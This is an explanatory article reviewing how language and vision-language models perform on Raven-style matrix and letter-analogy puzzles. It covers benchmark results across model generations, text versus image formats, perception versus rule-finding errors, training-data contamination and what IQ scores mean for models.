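About 46% of its mistakes followed a valid but less abstract rule. For example, if "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the intended rule is to sort the letters, but a solver could instead swap the second and fourth letters, which gives a different answer on the next string. Lewis and Mitchell had found that 39% of people's errors followed such alternative rules.

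This experiment cannot show that counting alone explained the earlier failures, because the two versions of GPT-4 also differed in whether they could write out their reasoning. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning and usually did so at length. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning rather than the code. Testing a version that could write out its reasoning but not run code would have separated the two effects.

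Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation for a different reason. The prompt includes the whole shuffled alphabet, so a solver can find the letter after b without knowing that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 was right every time Lewis and Mitchell asked it for the next letter. They said the point of the test was to understand "next" in an unfamiliar order.

Their argument is strong for one-letter steps, though a model that can find the next letter when asked may still fail to do so within a longer problem. Counting also seems unlikely to explain the results with moved blanks, because a matrix has the same rules and digits wherever the blank is.

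Newer models mostly no longer struggle with the shuffled alphabet. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 of these problems each. They don't mention giving the models code tools.

| Model (2026) | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
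| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people averaged on two-letter steps in Webb and colleagues' study. Even at low effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the one-letter problems. The earlier failures were therefore due to particular models or how people prompted them, not a fixed limit on what language models can do. The results do not show how GPT-3 solved the original problems in 2022. Long and colleagues also used a benchmark that had been public for some time, and they did not test matrices.

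### Testing GPT-4 on arithmetic rules

Unlike the digit matrices, I-RAVEN includes a rule in which two numbers add up to a third. Hersche and colleagues used I-RAVEN to compare language models with ARLC, their neuro-symbolic solver. They gave 500 single-shape puzzles to GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and Meta's Llama-3 70B (released in 2024).

The models' scores depended heavily on how much of the problem the researchers had already broken down.

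| How the researchers asked | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from eight options | 46.8% | 22.8% |
| Write the missing panel, all attributes together | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| Write the missing panel, one attribute at a time | 91.4% | 83.2% |
| The same, taking the most common of seven answers | 93.2% | 84.8% |

In the one-attribute format, the question about number in the grey matrix would be "row 1: 1, 2, 3; row 2: 2, 3, 4; row 3: 3, 4," and the model would have to write 5. A separate question would cover shape. Separating the attributes shows the model that each one has its own rule, which people have to discover. GPT-4's 93.2% is a zero-shot score, but it took 21 queries per puzzle and a lot of help.

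With this help, GPT-4 predicted the right value at least 99.5% of the time for constant, progression and distribution-of-three rules. For arithmetic rules, its accuracy was 73.6%, and it fell to 27.1% when all the attributes were presented together.

Of 68 GPT-4 errors that Hersche and colleagues examined, 32 fitted a rule that the model could have drawn from only part of the matrix. In these cases GPT-4 may not have checked its guess against the other rows. In one example, the rows were 8, 2, 6, then 1, 0, 1, then 8, 7 and a gap. The third number in each row is the first minus the second, so the answer is 1. GPT-4 wrote 6, as if the last row were counting down from 8, but the first row doesn't follow that pattern.

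### Longer rows and larger numbers

I-RAVEN's test puzzles and answers are online, and its rows are short. Hersche and colleagues therefore created I-RAVEN-X, which has ten panels per row and values of up to 1,000. In an addition problem, the last panel is the sum of the nine before it. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) then tested reasoning models, which generate many intermediate steps before they answer.

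| Solver | Queries per puzzle | I-RAVEN, single shape | I-RAVEN-X, values up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B (2024), with 16 solved examples | 21 | 85.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 21 | 93.2% | 76.6% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, medium effort (January 2025) | 1 | 86.6% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 1 | 80.6% | 82.8% |
| ARLC, rules learned from puzzles | – | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| ARLC, rules programmed by hand | – | 99.6% | 99.7% |

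The scores in the last column look respectable, but a solver could reach 77% without understanding arithmetic at all. Each puzzle has three attributes (shape, size and colour), and the generator picks one of four rules for each. Arithmetic never applies to shape, so size and colour each have a one-in-four chance of following it. Suppose a solver masters every other rule and picks the right value for a fraction $a$ of the arithmetic attributes. Its expected score is then about

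$$A = \left(1 - \frac{1-a}{4}\right)^2$$

The eight options contain only two values for each attribute, so guessing gives $a = 0.5$ and a score of 77%. GPT-4 and Llama-3 did no better. When they had to write the value themselves, GPT-4 was right on 8.4% of the arithmetic attributes and Llama-3 on 0.4%.

Camposampiero and colleagues report much higher arithmetic accuracy for the reasoning models, 60.8% for o3-mini and 65.8% for R1. But these models chose from the eight options, where a random choice gives the right value half the time, so the two sets of figures are not comparable and the reasoning models' advantage in arithmetic is smaller than it looks. Putting their figures into the formula gives expected scores of 81% and 84%, close to their actual scores, so arithmetic seems to account for nearly all of their mistakes.

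The reasoning models did have the clear advantage of taking the test much more like a person does. They received the whole puzzle in one prompt, with no solved examples, and did not need the researchers to separate the attributes for them.

ARLC either trained on matrices or had the rules built in, so comparing it with language models doesn't test whether they can solve matrices without training. Its results show that a small system with the right structure can do this arithmetic reliably. The version with learned rules got 95.3% of the arithmetic attributes right with values up to 1,000, although its average overall score was no higher than R1's. Hersche and colleagues acknowledge that ARLC is tailored to the task, while language models are more general.

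### Uncertain attributes

Text matrices normally help the solver by giving exact values for only the relevant attributes. In one test, Camposampiero and colleagues added as many as ten irrelevant attributes with random values to every panel. In another, they replaced each value with three possible values and their probabilities. Instead of "3 shapes", a panel might have a 10% chance of 2, a 70% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4.

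| I-RAVEN-X, values up to 1,000 | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values, no irrelevant attributes | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Uncertain values, harshest setting | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 17.0% | 23.2% |

Each change alone reduced accuracy moderately, but together they brought both models close to the chance level of 12.5%. A solver could remove the uncertainty and recover the exact puzzle by taking the most probable value each time, because the true value always had a probability above 50%.

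The models may have failed partly because of the amount of text. With ten extra attributes, the 29 visible panels contain 377 attributes, each with three possible values and their probabilities. The researchers limited the models' reasoning to 25,000 tokens and counted the first option as the answer if they could not find one in the response. In the hardest condition, o3-mini used more than 18,000 tokens on average, so it may have reached the limit on some puzzles. Camposampiero and colleagues consider two possible causes, the complexity of the prompts and a more general weakness in reasoning about probabilities, but their experiment does not separate them.

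## Can models solve matrices from the picture without training on them?

A text matrix lists the attributes of its shapes, while a solver that starts from the picture has to find them itself. Vision-language models can work from nearly the same picture a person would see. The models of 2023 and 2024 mostly did badly. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a few points of people on a set of 141 matrices, but other leading models did much worse on the same puzzles.

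### How a picture reaches the language model

A vision-language model usually consists of a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder converts the image into a list of embeddings called visual tokens, and the language model processes these together with the question. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most encoders process the image only once, without access to the question. The encoder therefore does the same calculation whether the question is about the number of shapes or their colour.

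The students in Carpenter and colleagues' eye-movement study looked back at the panels repeatedly as their guesses about the rule changed. In most vision-language models, by contrast, the language model can access the visual tokens again but not the picture. If the encoder has lost the difference between two shades of grey, the language model can't recover it by reasoning.

### The first scores

Microsoft's Kosmos-1 was one of the first general models to take a Raven-style test. *Language Is Not All You Need* (2023) describes a test of 50 six-option problems from several websites, on which random guessing would average about 17%. The model received the panels one at a time instead of as a page, and it solved 11 problems (22%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five, so the score is weak evidence of any ability.

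Later that year, *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023) reported trials of GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 to accept images. The model could give reasonable answers when shown a whole question page as a single image, but its answers were more reliable when the researchers cut the page into separate figures. Cutting up the page removes part of the visual task, because the model no longer has to work out where each panel begins and ends. The trials were demonstrations on a few examples and were not scored as a test.

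Kian Ahrabian and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested 24 models on three sets of Raven-style puzzles. Models with openly available weights did very badly. They "couldn't get anything out of it", Ahrabian said in USC Viterbi's *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?* (2024). GPT-4V was "relatively good at reasoning" but far from perfect.

On MaRs-VQA, also from 2024, random guessing would score 25% on average, and people average 69%. Cao and colleagues found that the models of the time did worse than people, even with the help in the prompt.

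All these models are now several generations old. Their scores are useful mainly as a starting point for measuring progress.

### Ten models on RAVEN pictures

NeuroCognition, the benchmark in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, includes 140 picture matrices from RAVEN, 20 for each of the seven layouts. For each puzzle, models received one image containing the matrix and its eight options, with instructions to analyse the rows and columns, infer the rules and choose an answer. The prompt contained no solved examples, and each model answered each puzzle once.

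The table gives the average over all seven layouts and the scores for three of them. Each layout has only 20 puzzles, so one puzzle is worth five points.

| Model | All layouts | One central shape | 3×3 grid of shapes | Two shapes side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49% | 55% | 65% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 55% | 65% | 25% |
| GLM 4.6V | 36% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 25% | 35% | 5% |
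| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 15% | 45% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| GLM 4.5V | 13% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10% | 15% | 20% | 0% |
| People | 81% | – | – | – |
| Chance | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The researchers did not test people on these pictures. They took the human score of 81% from the 2019 paper that introduced RAVEN, although Zhang and colleagues give 84% for it. The best model scored more than 30 points below either figure, and the bottom three did no better than guessing.

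Even the better scores may slightly overstate the models' ability. The pictures come from the original RAVEN, so a model that received all eight options in one image could have used the counting shortcut. The low scores suggest that most models either didn't use it or couldn't read the options well enough for it to work.

Across the ten models, picture scores barely correlated with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). Some models were also disadvantaged by their settings. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, which had been using up their output limits before answering, and ran GPT-5 at its default medium effort.

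### Easier as text for models, harder for people

NeuroCognition also has 200 text matrices, in which each cell contains a string of characters, such as "aeiOuEsTH", rather than a description of a picture. One rule applies to the rows and another to the columns. For example, the strings might get longer from left to right or always contain an even number of vowels. Nine people each solved 15 of these puzzles with eight options and another 15 in which they had to write the missing string.

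| Solver | Text, eight options | Text, written answer | Pictures, eight options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% | 27.9% |
| People | 43.0% | 44.4% | 81.4% |

The models did better on text than on pictures, while people found the text version much harder and rated the mental effort it required at 6.5 out of 7. The researchers conclude that the models' worse performance on pictures comes from the models rather than the task.

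That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the two sets contain different puzzles with different rules. A person who can easily tell five circles from four may find counting lower-case vowels tedious, but that is little evidence about text in general. The results do rule out the simplest explanation, that the picture puzzles are harder for everyone.

### Hints that did not help

In another experiment, NeuroCognition added a list of possible patterns to the prompt. For pictures, the list included all five of Carpenter and colleagues' rule types.

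The hints had no significant average effect on the ten models, with pictures or with text. The researchers infer that the models struggle with the abstract reasoning itself, not with knowing which patterns to consider. With pictures, though, the hints could instead have failed because the models misread the images. A model that counts four circles where there are five cannot use the rule "add one", even if the prompt states it.

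The models' written reasoning contains both kinds of failure. Sometimes models described features or patterns that were not in the picture. At other times they overlooked a simple rule and proposed a more elaborate one, such as a "symmetry grid". On one 3×3 layout, GPT-5 described a rule that combined panels to fill all nine positions, but the actual pattern was simpler.

A third kind of error appeared when models had to write a string. GPT-5 wrote "aeiOuEsTH" for a cell that needed five lower-case vowels and four capital letters. The string has four capitals but only four lower-case vowels. It does satisfy GPT-5's own version of the rule, which required six vowels of either case.

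### A score close to people's

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested newer models on 1,391 puzzles of five kinds, including 141 matrices of geometric figures and 146 matrices made from pictures of real objects. Every puzzle has four options, so chance is 25%.

The human comparison is unusually well matched. Twenty adults answered 30 puzzles each, without practice problems, feedback or a time limit. In total, they gave 60 answers to geometric matrices and 60 to object matrices.

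| Solver | Geometric matrices | Object matrices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 44.0% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 85.1% | 80.1% |
| Average of 17 older or smaller models | 28.9% | 46.0% |
| People | 88.3% | 96.7% |

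GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.1% on geometric matrices is statistically indistinguishable from the human score. With only 60 human answers, the true human average could plausibly be from about 78% to 94%. This is the clearest case so far of a general model solving picture matrices about as well as people, with one answer per puzzle and no solved examples. The model was still well behind people on the object matrices.

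These scores look much better than those on NeuroCognition, partly because there are fewer options. If a solver either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the proportion it knows is

$$k = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

where $s$ is its score and $c$ is the chance level. This gives 42% for Qwen3-VL-235B on the RAVEN pictures, and 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 84% for people on VRIQ's geometric matrices. The lead that remains for GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to come from the number of options, although the puzzles themselves also differ.

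The gaps between the leading models on VRIQ are less trustworthy. GPT-5.6 Sol could generate up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while the script for the other commercial models set a limit of 1,024. That limit may have cut off Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro before they finished, because reasoning models often need far more tokens. In Han and colleagues' tests of visual puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 used an average of more than 31,000.

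Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also shrank every image to at most 250,000 pixels, the size of a 500 by 500 square, which could hide fine detail in a picture containing a whole matrix and its options. Both choices probably make VRIQ underestimate what some of the models could do.

The puzzles also may not have been new to the models, because some of the geometric ones are altered versions of problems from public aptitude and civil-service tests. The same doubt applies to chatbots' widely publicised scores on online IQ tests.

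### Did the models fail to see, or fail to find the rule?

A model can choose the same wrong option because it misread a panel or because it read every panel correctly but picked the wrong rule. To tell these errors apart, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked five models to describe each puzzle, as if to someone who could not see it, before solving it. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to compare each description with one that people had checked and judge whether the model had reported the objects, panels and options correctly. Its judgments matched those of human judges 93% of the time.

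This test included only object puzzles that a person could describe fully in words without giving away the rule, and 98 of these were matrices. The counts below follow from the published results for those 98.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers after a correct description | Wrong answers after a faulty description | Right answers after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 77 | 4 | 73 | 19 of 92 |
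| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40 | 18 | 22 | 7 of 29 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 9 | 3 | 16 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 12 of 12 |

The weakest model, LLaVA, rarely described a puzzle correctly, and nearly all its wrong answers came with faulty descriptions. In the strongest models, most wrong answers followed correct descriptions. This pattern may suggest, but doesn't establish, that reasoning becomes the main obstacle once models can perceive the puzzles accurately.

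The last column gives reason to doubt that conclusion. When their descriptions were faulty, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL did no better than guessing, as one would expect if they had misread the puzzle. But Claude Opus 5 was right every time its description was faulty, so it must have extracted what it needed from the picture, then omitted or misstated something in the description. For the best models, descriptions do not reliably record what they saw. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues likewise caution that a model may do hidden reasoning before it writes the description, and that a faulty description is not a reliable sign of failure.

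As a more direct test, the researchers gave three of the five models a checked, error-free description along with the picture to see how much each improved.

| Model | Object matrices, picture only | With a perfect description added |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 21.4% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 89.8% |

When given the correct information as text, LLaVA gained the equivalent of 15 puzzles, although it had got 73 wrong after a faulty description. Poor vision cannot have been the only problem for most of those 73, because the model still failed with the correct information. Counting faulty descriptions therefore overstates how much better vision alone would help. Even the gains may be partly due to text being easier for the model to use.

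These results come from puzzles that are easy to put into words, which probably demand the least of a model's vision. GPT-4o solved 87.8% of them but only 29.8% of VRIQ's geometric matrices, which are much closer to Raven's. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on the geometric ones.

### Evidence from geometric puzzles

The best available comparison for Raven-style figures is between RAVEN puzzles presented as text and as pictures. Camposampiero and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini the figures' attributes as numbers, and it solved 86.6% of I-RAVEN puzzles with a single central shape. A later model in the same series, o4-mini, solved five of NeuroCognition's 20 picture puzzles with that layout, or 25%.

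A gap of about 60 points is hard to explain by the small sample of 20 puzzles and the differences in models and wrong answers alone. The rules are the same in both cases, so models of this generation apparently had trouble mainly with getting from the picture to the attributes, which includes deciding which attributes matter as well as reading their values.

Studies of ARC suggest something similar. In ARC, a few pairs of coloured grids show a rule that the solver must apply to a new grid. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gap between models and people on such puzzles comes primarily from visual perception. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) reports that models given images often stated the intended rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

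Models also make mistakes on visual tasks that have no hidden rule. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes ActiveVision, a set of 85 problems, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing or the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, with 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. None of the six counted the tangled loops correctly in any of five attempts.

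These problems require the solver to scan the whole image carefully, which a simple matrix panel hardly requires, so the results do not mean that such models cannot count three circles. They do show that a model can be excellent at reasoning and coding but poor at close visual inspection, so we cannot infer from its other abilities that it has read a matrix correctly.

OpenAI's o3 solved more matrices when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave it a tool for running code, which let it crop, enlarge and rotate the image. Its score rose from 35.5% to 46.8% on geometric matrices and from 62.3% to 75.3% on object matrices. The tool also gave the model extra computation and a way to do exact arithmetic, so the improvement may not have come from better vision.

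The two kinds of failure can occur together. In one matrix of patterns made from black and white circles, a circle that was black in both of the first two columns disappeared in the third. Over nearly six minutes, o3 cropped the image 13 times and ran a circle-detection program eight times with different settings. It noticed that the patterns were getting bigger, but it miscounted the circles in several panels and never found the rule about the black ones. The wrong counts would have made that rule very hard to find, but o3 might have missed it even with correct counts.

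Neither misreading the picture nor failing to find the rule explains all the errors. Misreading was probably the larger obstacle on geometric matrices for most models released up to 2025, since similar models did well on the same rules in text. On pictures of familiar objects, which models recognize well, they still fail about one puzzle in ten for another reason, most likely because they don't find the rule. No one has yet tested the strongest models on the same geometric matrices with and without a perfect description, which would settle the question for Raven's own kind of figure.

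### The models of late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models on a full set of Raven-type matrices. The closest is VisRO, a collection of 24 kinds of computer-generated visual puzzle that Han and colleagues built to train and test vision-language models. Most are not matrix puzzles but tasks such as mazes, jigsaws, paper folding, overlapping symbols and counting blocks. In one kind, called "logic matrix", the solver must complete a matrix or apply a combination of rules.

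Each kind of puzzle has a standard version and a shifted version, in which the scenes are more complex or the generator uses different rules or a different visual style. Han and colleagues gave five commercial or open models 60 puzzles of each kind in each version, with no training, no tools and no time limit. All five models ran at their highest reasoning setting.

| Model | All 24 kinds, standard | All 24 kinds, shifted | Logic matrix, standard | Logic matrix, shifted |
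|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% | 96.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30.1% | 11.0% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 28.3% | 14.0% | 28.3% | 0.0% |

Judging by their overall scores, the best models have become much better at solving unfamiliar visual puzzles, but they still sometimes misread what is in the picture. For example, GPT-6 Astra read the symbols correctly in only 55.0% of the standard overlapping-symbol puzzles and 33.3% of the shifted ones.

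Gemini 4 Argon missed one of the 60 standard matrix puzzles and one of the 60 shifted ones. GPT-6 Astra missed two of the standard puzzles but 48 of the shifted ones, and three other models solved none of the shifted ones. Guessing among eight options would almost certainly produce at least one right answer in 60, so the shifted puzzles probably required the solver to construct a whole grid, which is one of the answer formats for this task. If so, the lower scores on the shifted puzzles could be due to the answer format, the harder rules or both.

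Gemini 4 Argon scored 98.3% on the shifted puzzles, which shows that a model can solve them from the picture without training on VisRO. For at least this model, neither seeing the picture nor finding the rule was a serious obstacle. VisRO has no human scores for comparison, and a single task of this kind cannot represent the full range of Raven's problems.

Han and colleagues trained three small, older models, with three to seven billion weights each, on all 24 kinds of puzzle. The best of them solved 50.0% of the standard logic matrices. Gemini 4 Argon solved nearly twice as many with no practice on the task.

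### New papers about old models

Some of the most pessimistic reports from 2026 concern much older models. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 language models a set of IQ tests first published in 1996. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions but only 103 on visual ones, some of which asked for the next image in a matrix. Every model scored zero on questions that involved counting shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern.

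The article appeared in June 2026, but the models it tested included GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which date from 2023. The gap in performance between text and pictures is real for that generation and fits the other early results, but it is not evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 4.

Sule, Ince and colleagues concluded in *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (November 2026) that current models still struggle with abstract visual reasoning. They based this mainly on testing and further training two small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Their best training mixture raised accuracy from 24.7% to 48.8% on a mixed set of visual puzzles, but after some other training runs, models repeated themselves endlessly or gave no answer. The findings are useful for understanding small models, but the best general models that month were far more capable.

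## Could the models have seen these puzzles before?

GPT-5.6 Sol came close to people's score on VRIQ's geometric matrices without any practice from the testers, but it may have practiced on similar puzzles in training, since some of the matrices are altered versions of public ones. Researchers call it "contamination" when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders mostly have to look for signs of contamination in the scores. The website TrackingAI does this by comparing models' scores on two matrix tests, one that anyone can take online and one that it keeps off the internet.

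### Four kinds of earlier exposure

A model may have trained on the exact puzzle. If its training data included the grey matrix and the answer, it could reply "five grey circles" without using the rows. It would do very well on puzzles from its training data, but its scores on new ones would reflect its real ability. Testers can check for this by changing a puzzle so that its answer changes. Suppose stars, hearts and arrows replace the squares, circles and triangles, and every panel gains one shape. The answer becomes six grey hearts, and the puzzle is about as hard as before. A model that solves many originals but few altered copies has probably memorized answers.

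A model may instead have trained on other puzzles from the same generator. It could then have learned the generator's rules and attributes, along with any flaw in the wrong answer choices, such as RAVEN's counting shortcut. New puzzles from that generator would not reveal this advantage, because they share these features. The tester has to change the generator, as Camposampiero and colleagues did when they gave I-RAVEN-X longer rows and larger numbers.

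Exposure to the general format is harder to avoid. Text from the web almost certainly includes advice on solving matrices, such as looking for a feature that increases along the row. A model that has learned this advice starts each puzzle with a short list of likely rules, which helps with conventional matrices but not with those that use an unusual rule. NeuroCognition's hints had no significant average effect, perhaps because the models already knew the patterns in them.

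The fourth possibility is reinforcement learning on similar puzzles. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks the answers, and the model's weights change to make successful attempts more likely. Matrices suit this method because a computer can generate them and mark the answers. A model that has practiced on thousands of matrices is more like the networks trained on PGM than like a person taking the test for the first time. Searching its pretraining text would not reveal this practice. The developer could settle the question by listing the training tasks or by testing the model before and after this stage. Outsiders can only check whether a model has improved much more on matrices than on equally hard puzzles of less familiar kinds.

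### How TrackingAI tests models

Maxim Lott, who runs TrackingAI, first gave chatbots matrix tests as pictures, and they all failed, though GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly from an image it had misread. He then described every puzzle in words, aiming for enough detail that "a smart blind person" could draw it (*AIs ranked by IQ*, 2024).

The puzzles came from *IQ Test*, a free online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 visual patterns and a 25-minute time limit, and its worked example has six answer options. Results range from 85 to 145, and 100 is the population average.

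Lott gave each model the test twice and averaged the results. GPT-4 got 13 questions right on average, for an estimated IQ of 85. Mensa Norway gives no scores below 85, so Lott extended the scale downwards at three points per question, the rate he had noticed near the bottom of the scale. A random guesser gets about 5.8 questions right, which gives an IQ of 63.5 on the extended scale. Lott also simulated a million random guessers to see how many each model beat.

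By April 2025, TrackingAI was averaging each model's seven most recent runs, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Averaging reduces the effect of luck within a run, but not the effect of which puzzles are on the test. A model that can solve 86% of puzzles of this kind will get 30 out of 35 on average, but its score will typically vary by about two puzzles, or about six IQ points, from one set of 35 to another. CryptoSlate criticised TrackingAI for publishing no error margins and for not explaining clearly how it prompts the models or converts their scores.

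### Public and private scores

Lott wrote a second set of questions and kept them offline in case the public ones were in the models' training data. OpenAI's o1 had answered 25 of the 35 public questions correctly. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 kept a significant lead over other models on the new set. Its lead therefore did not come only from memorizing the public test.

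Most models still scored lower on the private test. These are the April 2025 figures that CryptoSlate reported:

| Model | Public test | Private test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 lower |
| o1 Pro, puzzles in words | 122 | 107 | 15 lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 lower |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 lower |
| o1 Pro, puzzles as images | 86 | 97 | 11 higher |

GPT-4o's 64 is about what random guessing would earn if the private test uses a similar scale.

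A rough calculation shows how much remembering it would take to produce o3's 20-point gap. If each question is worth three points all the way up the scale, 136 means about 30 right answers out of 35, and 116 means about 23. Suppose the two tests are equally hard, and o3 remembers the answers to a fraction $m$ of the public questions and solves the rest at its private-test rate $a$. Its public score would be

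$$s = m + (1-m)\,a$$

With $s = 30/35$ and $a = 23/35$, $m$ is about 0.58, or 20 of the 35 questions. The number is so large because o3 would have solved about 13 of those 20 anyway, so remembering all 20 adds only about seven correct answers. It would need to remember fewer if they were mostly hard questions.

The private test may also simply be harder, as CryptoSlate said a year later. But an IQ score is supposed to correct for difficulty, because it compares a solver with people who took the same test:

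$$\mathrm{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the number of right answers, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores. A harder test lowers $\mu$ as well as $x$, so a person's IQ should stay about the same. Difficulty can explain the gap only if the private test's human norms are inaccurate, or if its puzzles are harder for models than for people. Both are quite possible for a homemade test.

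The o1 Pro results make both simple explanations less convincing. If the private test were harder in every format, the model should have done worse on its images too, yet it did better. o1 Pro may have trained on text about the public puzzles, which would help most when the puzzles came as text. Lott's 2024 post included examples of his descriptions. Or the private images may have been easier to read. The gap is a reason to suspect exposure, but the scores cannot show how much of the gap exposure caused.

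A better experiment would give both tests to people who had seen neither. If their scores also fell by 20 points on the private test, that test's norms would explain the drop. Altered copies of the public puzzles would be even better, because each copy would be about as hard as its original. Chierchia and colleagues made such versions of each MaRs-IB problem.

### The private scores catch up

Image scores on the public test rose quickly. In June 2025, o3 scored 86 from images, according to TrackingAI's figures, while Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) listed its text-only version at 135. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that the image version of GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 145 by April 2026, tied for first place with Grok-4.20 Expert Mode.

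That is the highest score Mensa Norway awards, so the public test could no longer distinguish between the best models. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports a higher score, which cannot come from Mensa Norway's scale. TrackingAI may have extended the scale upwards, as Lott had extended it downwards. At three points per question, a perfect result would be 151.

The public images had been online for years, so these scores alone are weak evidence that models had learned to solve new matrices. The private test gives better evidence. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reports that several versions of GPT-5.6, including the image versions, scored 136 on it in July 2026. Claude 5 Fable had the next highest score, 130. These were the first reported scores of 130 or more on the private set.

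If TrackingAI did not change its private test, the best reported image score on it rose from o1 Pro's 97 to 136 in 15 months. Remembering the Mensa Norway puzzles cannot explain this rise, which is also consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's strong result on VRIQ.

But "offline" means only that the questions are not on the public web. To test a company's models, TrackingAI has to send the questions to that company's servers, and it has done so repeatedly. This does not show that any company trained on them, but they become less private the longer the test stays in use. The GPT-5.6 models' identical scores of 136 are also a little odd for averages over several runs. The models may all have missed the same few questions, or the private test may have its own ceiling.

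### What does an IQ of 136 mean for a model?

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 136 on one matrix test would put it above about 99% of people. On VRIQ's geometric matrices, however, it scored slightly below the average adult.

Time limits may be part of the reason. Mensa Norway allows people an average of 43 seconds per puzzle, while the people in VRIQ had no limit. A model's right answers on the Mensa test count the same however much computation it uses, so its IQ score compares untimed work with timed human work. Human norms also include the results of people who were nervous or tired. A clinical psychologist who tested a chatbot for Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* said it showed no sign of anxiety, poor concentration or lack of effort.

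An IQ score is useful mainly because it predicts how well people do on other mental tests. Across NeuroCognition's ten models, scores on picture matrices had almost no link to scores on standard benchmarks. Ten models are a small sample, but this result gives little reason to treat a matrix score as a measure of a model's general intelligence.

Similarly, at the bottom of the scale, choosing each answer by rolling a die would give an average IQ score of 63.5, though a person with that score can hold a conversation and learn new tasks.

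The psychologist Russell Warne goes further in *What is the IQ of artificial intelligence?* (2025), arguing that IQ tests measure traits rooted in human biology and consciousness, so giving a machine an IQ has no scientific basis. One can accept his conclusion without deciding whether machines understand anything, because the lack of norms for machines is reason enough. A model's raw score, such as 30 of 35 unseen puzzles solved, is still valid even if it can't be converted into an IQ.

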